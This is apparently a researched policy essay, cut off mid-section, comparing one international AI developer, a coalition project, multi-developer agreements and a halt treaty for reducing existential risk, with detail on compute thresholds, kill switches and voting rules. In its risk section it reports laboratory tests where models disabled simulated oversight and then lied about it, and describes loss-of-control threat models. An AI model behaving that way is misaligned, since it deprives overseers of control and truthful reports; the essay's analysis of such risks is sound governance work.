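# One international AI developer or many developers under agreement: which would better reduce existential risk

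## The choice and the risks it is meant to reduce

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about who, if anyone, should build the most advanced artificial intelligence. Some want states to create one international organisation to do the work and to forbid everyone else from doing it. Some would let several developers continue under a treaty that limits computing power and requires inspections and common safety rules. Others want states to stop all such development, including their own. All three proposals are meant to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a disaster from which humanity could never recover.

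The dispute is mostly about AI systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can, though definitions vary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as performance at human level across all cognitive domains. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, uses a stricter definition, requiring AI to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AI systems could by then do the research that improves AI. This could lead to very fast progress, which researchers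 call an intelligence explosion.

Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability of their time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Few companies build frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in Artificial Analysis's October index (2026), with Google next. The best Chinese model came 22nd in the mid-November user votes reported in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking by the Chinese site IT之家. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts China about seven months behind the United States.

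### The risks

Loss of control comes first in much of this literature. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, makes such scenarios more likely. Developers cannot easily rule it out, because training automatically adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, the model weights, until the outputs score well on an objective that captures only part of what the developers want. Nobody can yet tell from the weights how the model will act in situations unlike those in its training.

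In laboratory tests, some models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. An actual loss of control would require much greater capabilities, a tendency to use them against oversight, and a setting that gave the system the opportunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded, on evidence from before December 2025, that systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but such a judgement can soon be out of date. Experts disagree widely about the risk. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that the capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at everything. The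 survey shows how worried the field is, but it is weak evidence of how likely the outcome is.

Misuse does not require misalignment, since a system that does exactly what its user wants can help a user who wants to cause mass death. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It is uncertain how much protection the difficulty of obtaining materials still provides. The risk of cyberattack is better documented. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI has limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers. In testing, the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Such a restriction works only while the developer keeps the weights to itself, because anyone who copies them has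 the model and nobody can recall the copy.

War between states over AI could start in at least two ways. AI might weaken nuclear deterrence, for instance by making a first strike look winnable, or a state might attack a rival's AI project before it succeeds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says other states could fear that a country with a national project would use advanced AI against their security, sovereignty, prosperity and prestige. Forethought suggests that if governments came to believe AGI was near, some might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war to stop the United States from building it alone. Forethought also grants that many such threats are far from likely today. The argument depends on how governments might reason under fear, and there is no close precedent to test it.

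The remaining risk is a permanent seizure of power by a government, a company or a small group within either. Mass surveillance, propaganda and policing by AI could make a regime very hard to remove, especially if AI replaced the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. An intelligence explosion would increase this risk. A summary in Forethought's *Article Series* argues that if the explosion were large enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it.

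Authors weigh these dangers very differently, which explains much of their disagreement over institutions. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive misuse, war and tyranny, but that AI systems capable of permanently disempowering humanity would plausibly cause extinction. The Forethought note gives great weight to preventing a world dictatorship and aims to keep any single country from ending up in control of superintelligence. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, defines catastrophic and existential risks mainly as loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. That definition mentions neither war nor a seizure of power, and the study excludes military AI. Someone who fears a botched experiment above all will want few places where one can happen, but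 that concentration will worry someone who mainly fears a tyrant.

### Why rivals who fear the risks still race

Some of the people building frontier models also warn about them. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on the "real danger" that superhuman AI will cause civilisation-scale damage unless people intervene quickly, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. He has elsewhere put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale at 10 to 25%. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has indicated that he develops AI because others would build superintelligence without him.

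Competition, rather than hypocrisy, may explain this. Suppose two developers both think that six more months of testing would make their next models much safer. If only one waits, it loses customers, investors and influence over what comes next, and it is still exposed to whatever its rival releases. If both wait, each can gain by releasing first. Both may therefore release early, although both would have preferred that everyone wait. Race dynamics is the usual name for this pressure on rivals to spend less on safety so as not to fall behind, and researchers have modelled it formally. Governments face similar pressure, because a state that slows its own companies may let another state's companies take the lead.

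A developer convinced that its own model would probably end in catastrophe gains nothing by finishing first, so the argument applies only to developers who are unsure of the danger or who believe, as most seem to, that they would be more careful than their rivals.

A cautious developer or state cannot solve the problem by stopping on its own. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they explain why nearly every proposal in this debate is international.

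### Why control runs through computing power

An agreement needs something that outsiders can see, count and withhold. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the inputs to AI on this basis. The technical inputs are data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", and all three depend on skilled people. Data and algorithms are very easy to copy. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Compute comes from physical chips, and the capacity one user is using is unavailable to anyone else.

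Most of the compute used to develop a model goes into the training run, which sets the model's weights. In the main stage, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training then refines the model for particular uses. The size of a run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Total FLOP is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that capacity in use, times the length of the run in seconds. An inspector who knows the number and type of chips in a data centre can therefore work out the largest run it could complete in a given time.

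The size of a training run matters because larger runs have generally produced better models. Measures of basic performance improve smoothly with compute, a pattern called scaling laws, though particular skills can appear abruptly. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023. Developers achieved this mostly by buying more chips, since the chips themselves improved more slowly.

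A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which an agreement monitors, licenses or bans a training run. Scher and colleagues, for example, would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would have covered it.

The chips also come through a narrow supply chain. According to figures in Sastry and colleagues, mostly from 2020 to 2023, NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips of the usual type. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A few large cloud companies rented out much of the finished capacity. Newcomers cannot quickly replace these firms. ASML's machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A handful of governments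 could in principle track advanced chips from the factory to the data centre. Data centres are also conspicuous, since 20,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, although it is still possible to hide one underground or inside another industrial site.

Controlling compute is a better way to limit the development of frontier models than their use, because a copy of a finished model may run on a few dozen chips, which nobody can reliably find. Compute controls may also be weakening. Better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of compute. Developers increasingly improve models after the main stage of training, or let them compute for longer when answering. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one at a fraction of the cost. As a result, a compute threshold that covers every dangerous model today may miss some in a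 few years.

### Four arrangements

In the strictest form of the single-developer option, only one organisation may build AI above an agreed limit. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes such an organisation, with one secure facility and a global moratorium on large training runs elsewhere.

A coalition project is a single developer owned by a group of allied states. Under the proposal in the Forethought note, the project would start with the United States and eight of its allies. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and other countries that also stopped frontier training would receive a financial share and cheap, restricted access to the AI.

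Agreements that allow several developers come in two forms, which states could combine. A compute agreement regulates chips, data centres and the size of training runs. A safety-standards agreement sets shared rules on testing, containment and incident reporting, but does not cap what anyone may build. The World Internet Conference's recommendations lean toward shared standards, with comparable safety evaluations, checks on whether developers keep their commitments, and joint incident reporting. The study does not use a fixed compute threshold even to define frontier AI.

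A halt treaty bans everyone, including any joint project, from training AI above a limit. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States propose such a treaty, which could last decades. They conceded in 2025 that the political will for it did not yet exist.

| Arrangement | Who may build the most advanced AI | Who may not | Who decides | What others must verify |
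|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single developer for the world | One treaty-backed organisation | Everyone else | Its member governments | No large training runs elsewhere; safe conduct inside |
| Coalition project | One project of allied states | Other developers in member states; outside states that accept the terms | Member states, by weighted vote | Restraint by members and outsiders; no takeover by one member |
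| Several developers under agreement | Several developers, within shared limits or rules | Anyone who breaks the limits or rules | States set the rules; developers choose within them | Size of training runs, or safety tests and incident reports |
| Halt treaty | Nobody | Everyone, joint projects included | A council of states, at first the United States and China in the draft by Scher and colleagues | No training above the limit and no forbidden research |

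The options in these rows have more in common than their names suggest. A single developer for the world needs a ban on everybody else, and that ban is very nearly a halt treaty with one exemption. *Taking control* (2023), which also argues for MAGIC, acknowledges this, saying that a global compute cap would let the consortium do its research without a race. A compute agreement can use the same cap, chip registry and inspectors. Whether a cap amounts to a halt depends partly on the level of the limit and partly on what else the treaty forbids. Finke points out that a cap on training compute alone would not stop progress, because data and algorithms would go on improving. Scher and colleagues add restrictions on research for the same reason.

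The halt treaty, the world developer and a compute agreement could all fail if inspectors could not find a secret data centre. Advocates of a single developer therefore have to show not only that a ban is workable, but also that exempting one developer from it makes the world safer than exempting none or allowing several to operate under limits.

The arrangements may differ more in what happens when they fail. Breakout time is how long a state that leaves or breaks an agreement needs to build what the agreement forbade. It depends on the chips, data centres and trained staff the state still has when it leaves. For a state that has the chips but no data centre, the limiting factor is how fast it can build one. The fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and Finke recommends that any state give the same length of notice before withdrawing.

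## The case for one developer for the whole world

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis set out this position most clearly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, published in October 2023. Under their plan, states would create one research organisation by treaty and ban work on advanced AI everywhere else. Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, described the policy in more detail in *Taking control*, which he addressed to governments ahead of the AI Safety Summit in Britain that November.

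A shorter version had appeared a few weeks earlier in TIME's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, an opinion article that compared frontier AI with research on lethal pathogens. Governments ban such research or confine it to high-security laboratories, while ordinary drug development continues under a regulator. The comparison is a better argument for confining frontier AI than for giving one developer a monopoly, because many countries run high-security pathogen laboratories.

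### Why testing a finished model may come too late

Many plans for regulating AI have an auditor test a model once the developer has trained it. Hausenloy and colleagues think this is not enough for the most advanced systems, because they might improve rapidly during training. By the time the auditor starts work, a dangerous system may already exist, and thieves may already have copied it. Governments did not have to wait for someone to engineer a biological weapon before controlling such weapons. For AI, the equivalent would be constant oversight of every large training run, with a way to stop the run at the first signs of dangerous capabilities.

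The tests are also weak. *Taking control* argues that to rely on them, an auditor would need a complete list of dangerous scenarios, a complete list of dangerous capabilities and a reliable test for each, and that none of these exists. Users regularly find abilities in a model that its developer missed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that a developer must release a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do. Miotti adds that finding a dangerous ability would not help much, because in 2023 no company had a method that provably removed one from a trained model. That seems overstated, because deleting the model's weights would solve the problem unless the developer refused or somebody else had a copy.

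The MAGIC paper offers little evidence on how fast a model might become dangerous within one training run. Given the scaling laws, a developer who tests the model at intervals during the run would usually get some warning, but perhaps not of a skill that appears abruptly.

Even if regulators must intervene early, they could do so with more than one developer. Inspectors could watch training runs at five companies as well as at one consortium, and a regulator could license each run in advance. The case for a monopoly therefore depends on two further claims. The first is that nobody yet knows how to show in advance that a powerful model will be safe. Before training there is no model to test, so the evidence has to come from understanding the design, and developers do not yet understand current systems well enough to provide it. The second is that competition would discourage companies from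 adopting safer designs, which will probably be slower to build and less capable. An organisation without rivals can accept worse performance for as long as the research takes.

Together these claims lead to a moratorium for everyone except one laboratory, whose job is to find safe designs. Someone who thinks inspectors could hold several companies to the same standard can accept the argument for early intervention but reject the monopoly.

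### How the consortium would work

MAGIC has four defining features: exclusivity, a focus on safety, tight security and collective support from its member states.

Exclusivity depends on compute thresholds. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two. A run at or above the lower "Frontier Threshold" would bring closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits by the country where it takes place. A run at or above the higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default. The paper sets the moratorium limit at 10^24 FLOP and gives no number for the lower threshold. *Taking control* proposes a somewhat stricter rule. Between its "danger threshold" and its "moratorium threshold", a company could train a model only if it first convinced a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. MAGIC would set and revise both thresholds.

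Miotti set the limit of 10^24 FLOP by judgement. That was roughly the compute used to train ChatGPT, the vast majority of AI projects used far less, and existing models already did as well as strong human candidates in bar exams. The limit looks much tighter now. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 1,000 of them running at 40% of capacity would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. Many companies can afford that, so the moratorium would reach well beyond the handful of firms at the frontier and stop companies from training models of a kind already on the market.

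Enforcement would start with the cloud companies that rented chips to most AI developers. Member states would require these companies to block any training run above the limit. According to the proposal, this would need no new monitoring within each country, because cloud companies already tracked the size of customers' runs for billing and to enforce their terms of service. Members would then have to verify one another's enforcement. In the longer term they would also track AI chips, for example in a shared directory, and deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that stayed outside the treaty or broke it. One expert estimated that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably about 30, could at the time gather enough chips to train a leading model.

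The consortium's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and try to redesign them so that people could understand how they work and predict their limits. They might try "cognitive emulation", which builds a system to reason in steps resembling human thought, or they might separate the part of a system that models the world from the parts that plan and act. They would slowly build more capable systems only after they had one that matched existing models and was provably safe. If they could not prove it safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

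The case depends almost entirely on what would count as proof of safety. *Taking control* gives some examples: the developer can explain how the system reaches its conclusions, can prevent it from using certain facts, has a convincing case that it cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and can show that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. Miotti also points to the American nuclear regulator, which lets a reactor raise its neighbours' risk of cancer by at most 0.1%. Nuclear engineers can estimate this risk from the failure records of pumps, valves and operators, but AI researchers have no comparable records for systems that nobody has built. Miotti concedes that AI researchers do not know how to give any affirmative evidence of safety.

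If member governments held to the standard of proof, MAGIC might spend decades building nothing more capable than the models of 2023, and the world would in effect have a halt treaty and a research institute. If they relaxed the standard under pressure for results, MAGIC would become an ordinary frontier developer without competitors. The plan does not specify who could stop them from relaxing it.

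MAGIC would also run what *Taking control* calls a kill switch. Regulators would monitor frontier development, raise an alarm when risk passed an agreed level, and then order developers or cloud companies to halt a training run or withdraw a model. They would practise this every few months. In one suggested drill, a government would have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes, as if users had just found a way to launch serious cyberattacks with it. A government could set up this system without creating a monopoly, and Miotti wanted one major country to do so before any treaty existed.

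The laboratory would be among the most secure places on Earth. Its important systems would have no connection to the internet. Staff would undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, would know only their own part of the work, and would face prison for leaking it. Non-compete clauses would keep them from similar projects after they left. The paper suggests a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. It cites the Manhattan Project, in which about 130,000 people worked on the American atomic bomb, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. The example is a poor one because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. A theft of model weights would be worse, because the thief would have the finished model, whereas the Soviet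 Union still had to build its bomb.

Collective support means that any country could join and share in the results. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the first benefits to be scientific. MAGIC would build narrow AI systems for particular problems, like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and would share the discoveries with members after checking that they were safe to release. Sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing. General-purpose systems would come later, and members would divide the much larger profits. This gives small countries with no prospect of building frontier AI a good reason to sign. But the United States and China would give up a lead, and they may not consider a share of future medical discoveries a fair exchange.

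### What the authors concede

The paper lists the weaknesses of each feature of the plan. Safe designs carry a "safety tax", meaning that they take longer to develop and perform less well. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they had little empirical evidence that such designs would work. One reason they give for thinking them possible is that human beings are human-level systems and do not each cause human extinction, but this is weak evidence about systems far more capable than a person.

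Successful safety research at MAGIC could itself create a danger. Suppose its researchers learned to get the abilities of a large neural network from a much smaller one. The small network might be easier to control, but anyone who applied the technique to the largest existing models would make them far more powerful. MAGIC would therefore have to vet its safety research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. This weakens one of the main attractions of a public institution, that everyone could learn from its findings.

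Research at a single site might also be slower, since many groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. The MAGIC proposal acknowledges this and suggests, as a fallback, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. It accepts that this would make security and control harder. Because these laboratories would choose their own research under common limits, they would resemble several developers under an agreement. The remaining differences are that one organisation would own them all and that none would need to beat the others to market.

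Including more countries makes secrecy harder, because each government with nationals in the laboratory has a chance to place a spy there. The proposed compromise is to have many countries join the moratorium but give few people access to the research, through a selection process that weighs expertise, conflicts of interest, security and national balance. Most member countries would then enforce a ban on behalf of a laboratory whose work they could not see. The proposal relies on economic benefits and greater safety to persuade them to join anyway.

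MAGIC would also have to keep lowering its threshold as algorithms improved. This problem looks permanent. According to *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall and the number of actors who want it and can afford it grows.

The largest concession is that the MAGIC paper explicitly does not address whether states would accept the moratorium or what laws would enforce it. It describes the United States and a few other countries passing national bans, which would grow into a treaty. *Taking control* adds a deadline for most of the major AI powers to sign, November 2024, a year after the British summit, but no such treaty exists.

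The MAGIC paper cites the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, as a precedent for the ban. Manufacturers could replace those chemicals with others that did the same job. MAGIC, by contrast, would have to ask countries to give up frontier AI before it tried to invent a replacement.

### Monopolies and public laboratories under the same name

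People often call MAGIC a "CERN for AI", which causes confusion. European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to build machines that none of them could afford alone. Its largest accelerator is unique because of its cost, and no treaty forbids anyone else from building another. CERN is therefore good evidence that governments can run a joint laboratory, but it provides no evidence that they can suppress the laboratory's competitors.

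RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found five different concepts of such an organization in use. For existential risk, the most important difference is whether anyone outside the organization may keep building frontier models.

The proposal closest to MAGIC comes from Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he proposes merging frontier efforts into one civilian project, possibly spread across several sites. A small and growing coalition of companies and countries would first build data centres secure against the best-equipped thieves, then agree on how to keep more capable AI safe. It would scale its systems well beyond human intelligence, and distribute versions of them around the world, only after completing both steps.

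Brundage relies on a large lead rather than on the worldwide ban that MAGIC proposes. If the joint project were far enough ahead, it could take its time over safety, and a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety. Such a lead is easier to achieve than a ban, but it depends on most of the leading companies joining. Brundage leaves open how far the project should replace existing developers, and he is not sure that the plan is the right one.

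Most other versions of the proposal would add an international laboratory without restricting existing companies. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, has examined an international body for safety research. Such a body could produce tests and auditing tools that companies have little incentive to pay for. But it would probably not control the most capable systems, so it would depend on companies for access to them. Its researchers might also learn less about new dangers than researchers at those companies.

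In Europe, "CERN for AI" usually refers to industrial policy. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has used the phrase for very large data centres meant to speed up European AI, Swissinfo reported. In *CERN for AI*, Pataki, Reddel and Juijn propose that the European Union develop its own trustworthy models, with one centre for staff, up to five for computing, and participation open to like-minded countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a similar case for a partnership of what it calls bridge powers, arguing partly that businesses need AI tools they can control and rely on. Neither plan requires American or Chinese companies to stop developing AI.

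A public laboratory of this type might do useful safety research and give its members more say over AI. It would not end a race, and if it caught up with the frontier it would be one more competitor. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the version governments might fund would do little for safety, and that the version that would help, a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies, is probably unrealistic. The post expresses support for the merger if it were really on offer, but doubt that the heads of these companies would ever agree to it.

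### Who has argued for it since 2023

In 2023, the American president and the British prime minister had discussed an international institution for AI, according to TIME, and the UN secretary-general wanted one. Few of the people then calling for an institution meant a monopoly, and support for a worldwide monopoly seems to have declined since. No plan as detailed as MAGIC appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. In a reply under the LessWrong post, its author says that "almost nobody" explicitly argues for the pause and merger. The author drafted that reply with the AI model Claude and gives an impression without a count, but the published proposals are consistent with it.

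A few proposals come close to a single developer for the whole world. Rufo Guerreschi's undated *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* would create a worldwide consortium modelled on the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. *A Global AGI Agency*, also undated, would bring the main AI powers and companies together with United Nations support, but it keeps a large role for private firms.

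Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would favour a pause if every other major developer agreed to one. He said he had always dreamed that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near. His remarks, reproduced in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), show that someone who could help bring about joint work has some sympathy for it, though he did not call for a single organisation with a legal monopoly.

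Forethought has kept only part of the argument. It still wants one project to have at least a short monopoly on developing AGI, because even a pause of a few months during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable and because one project can protect its weights more easily. But it would give that monopoly to a coalition of states. It published this work in January 2026 and said it had no current plans to pursue the subject further.

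The AI Futures Project, an American research group, now favors many developers. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* included a version of events in which the leading American companies joined in one project, but its *AI 2040*, which six researchers published in July 2026, recommends that dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier under an international slowdown. Miotti himself now puts prohibition first, in the later plan *A Narrow Path*.

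## The case for one developer owned by a coalition of states

The MAGIC proposal does not explain why the United States would give up its lead to a laboratory that any country could join. The philosopher William MacAskill started from that problem in a note for Forethought. He looked for a joint project the American government might accept, then for ways to give other countries some real power over it. He called the result "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

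MacAskill tentatively thinks such a project is feasible and desirable, but he expects to be wrong about many of the details. He is more confident that someone should design a good version in advance, in case a shock suddenly makes governments want one. He has become more hesitant about the project since he first wrote the note. He now gives more weight to the possibilities that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that companies would learn to control their systems for ordinary commercial reasons. If both were true, there would be much less reason to create a monopoly.

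### What the coalition should improve on

MacAskill compares his project with three alternatives. The first is a project run by the American government alone. Partners would limit what any one country could do with AGI, which would reduce the risk of dictatorship. They would also bring money and talent, which might give the project a longer lead and so let it pause during an intelligence explosion. But a joint project would be more bureaucratic, and it might fall behind a rival or make incompetent decisions about safety. Secrets would also be harder to keep with more countries involved.

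Compared with private companies under regulation, an international project is more likely to gain a monopoly and so end the race between developers, and governments might protect the model weights better. It would also concentrate power more and probably produce less innovation. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate than one led by a coalition and more likely to include China, but MacAskill thinks it is much less feasible, and he worries about concessions to authoritarian governments and deadlock in the Security Council.

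Whether a coalition project is a good idea depends heavily on what would happen without it. Adding eight allies spreads power if the US government would otherwise take over AGI development alone, but the same project concentrates power if the work would otherwise be left to several competing companies. MacAskill lists that concentration among his main hesitations, along with poor decision-making and the novelty of the arrangement.

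MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from a monopoly on AGI, whether by law or by being far ahead, and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. MAGIC shares the first aim. The second explains why he wants a coalition of democracies. Each member would fear domination by the others and insist on checks. One democracy may elect a leader who wants to rule alone, but the typical leader in a group of nine is unlikely to want that. This is reassuring only if the typical member can stop the most powerful one, which depends heavily on the voting rules.

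### Members, outsiders and the limit on training

The United States would have eight co-founders. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with it in the "Five Eyes" group. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany have companies that are essential to the chip industry. MacAskill would like the other democracies to form a bloc before they approach Washington, because they would bargain better together. Other governments, and companies worth more than $1 trillion, could buy shares later. He admits that such a small founding group is unjust to most of the world's population.

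Taiwan would not be a founder, even though it is home to the chipmaker TSMC. MacAskill leaves it out to make Chinese membership more likely, and suggests that it invest later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization. China would be invited to join as an ordinary member.

In the note's summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. The more lenient draft treaty in the appendix would let a member allow a run above 10^27 FLOP if the project approved it and inspectors could check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research to a meaningful degree. The 10^27 FLOP limit is 1,000 times MAGIC's. At the chip speeds used earlier for MAGIC, a million H100s would take about 29 days to reach it, so most commercial developers could continue their work.

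A companion note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains the leniency. It argues for restricting only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, while promoting useful ones such as forecasting. This would give companies less reason to oppose the project, but Forethought is unsure that it is technically possible. One difficulty is that customers pay for models that write and test software, and those skills are also a large part of AI research.

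A state outside the project would be "in good standing" if it did not attack members and verifiably stayed below the training limit unless it had permission to exceed it. It would receive a share of the profits, access to the models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. States not in good standing would be excluded from all AI-related trade. Only members could buy frontier chips.

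The free shares would be small. The project would reserve 10% of its equity for states in good standing, with half divided equally among countries and half by population. If every country qualified, China, with about 17% of the world's people, would receive roughly 0.9%. That stake might be worth an enormous sum if AGI transformed the economy, but it would not make up for losing an independent AI programme that China's government thought necessary for its security.

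### Building faster in order to stop

The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would own what they made. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those that would otherwise take place, and would eventually build superintelligence.

MacAskill's proposal would speed up AI development, which he accepts in exchange for more control over what happens after AGI. He expects far more safety work to get done once AI systems can do the research themselves, so he wants the extra time to come after that point. He argues that human-level AI researchers could be useful without being perfectly aligned, because people could probably control them or pay them.

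If rivals' training compute kept doubling every six months, as it did for notable systems until early 2023, a training run three times larger than theirs would put the project roughly nine or ten months ahead, and one ten times larger about 20 months ahead. A rival with better algorithms or stolen weights would close the gap sooner. The plan also relies on the project's managers to slow down just when their systems become most valuable. If they did not, the larger runs would have brought the danger sooner without improving safety.

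### Protecting the project from its largest member

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have kill switches for the data centres, in case the American government tried to seize the centres after the project had created AGI. MacAskill suspects that the United States would refuse this. A milder alternative would let each founding country own a fixed fraction of the chips and destroy only its own.

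The founders would also hold the encrypted model weights in pieces, and decrypting the model would require the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founders. One way to enforce this is Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard cryptographic method. The decryption key becomes the constant term of a degree-five polynomial whose other coefficients are random, and each of the nine founders receives one point on its curve. Any six founders could combine their points to recover the polynomial and therefore the key, but five would learn nothing about the key because their points are consistent with every possible value.

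This encryption scheme protects a stored model better than one in use. A data centre needs the weights in usable form to run a model, and whoever controls the building might then be able to copy them. MacAskill includes the scheme only "if technically feasible". If the United States copied the weights while a model was running on its territory, its allies could refuse to decrypt later models but could not take back the copied one. The allies' kill switches would help only if they took effect before the United States moved the copy or disabled the switches.

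### Who could outvote whom

Voting power would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders would share 15%, and 10% would be reserved for states in good standing. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to later members, including companies, but companies could not vote.

The United States would hold at least 52% of the votes. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so it could settle them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. The United States could therefore block a major decision by itself, and so could any four founders together.

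MacAskill does not work out which coalitions would reach two-thirds of the votes. The calculation below, which is not his, assumes that the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes of 1.875% each. It varies who buys the 23% and whether the reserved shares carry votes. The note is unclear about whether they do. It ties votes to equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members would have none.

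| Which shares vote | United States alone | United States and five founders | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares, with states buying the whole 23% | 52.0% | 61.4% | 67.0% |
| All except the reserved 10% | 57.8% | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| All except the 23%, because companies bought it or nobody has yet | 67.5% | 79.7% | 87.0% |
| Founders' shares only | 77.6% | 91.6% | 100% |

If all votes are cast, the United States and five other founders would meet the founders' test but fall more than five percentage points short of two-thirds of the votes. They would need support from later members or from states in good standing. All nine founders together would only just reach two-thirds.

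If the 23% carries no votes, the United States has 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. Companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points for this majority to be permanent. But because the project would sell the shares in stages, the United States would also have two-thirds at the beginning if unsold shares did not count.

In MacAskill's main proposal, the founders' test would still protect the allies. The draft treaty omits that test and requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions, so the United States could decide alone which company to hire, what values to train into the AI, when to release the weights and whether to amend the treaty. The draft also omits the kill switches and the divided weights. Such a treaty could fail to achieve MacAskill's second aim, though restoring the missing clauses would be simple if the United States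 agreed.

Even in the stronger version, the list of major decisions covers deploying a model but not pausing its training. A supermajority would have to approve the project's "responsible scaling policy", which could include conditions for a pause. But in situations the policy did not cover, the American majority would decide whether to use the extra time that the monopoly was supposed to provide.

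Forethought's proposal deliberately limits the allies' influence. Forethought argues that giving them a say over a few decisions provides most of the benefit of an international project, and that leaving daily management to the United States makes the project quicker and more acceptable in Washington. Its main evidence that this arrangement can work is the satellite organisation.

### What the first Intelsat achieved

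In May 1961, a few weeks after Yuri Gagarin's flight, President Kennedy announced plans for a moon landing and a global satellite system. The United States could have built the system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains why the US government chose to work with partners. It wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build its own system, which would mainly serve rich countries.

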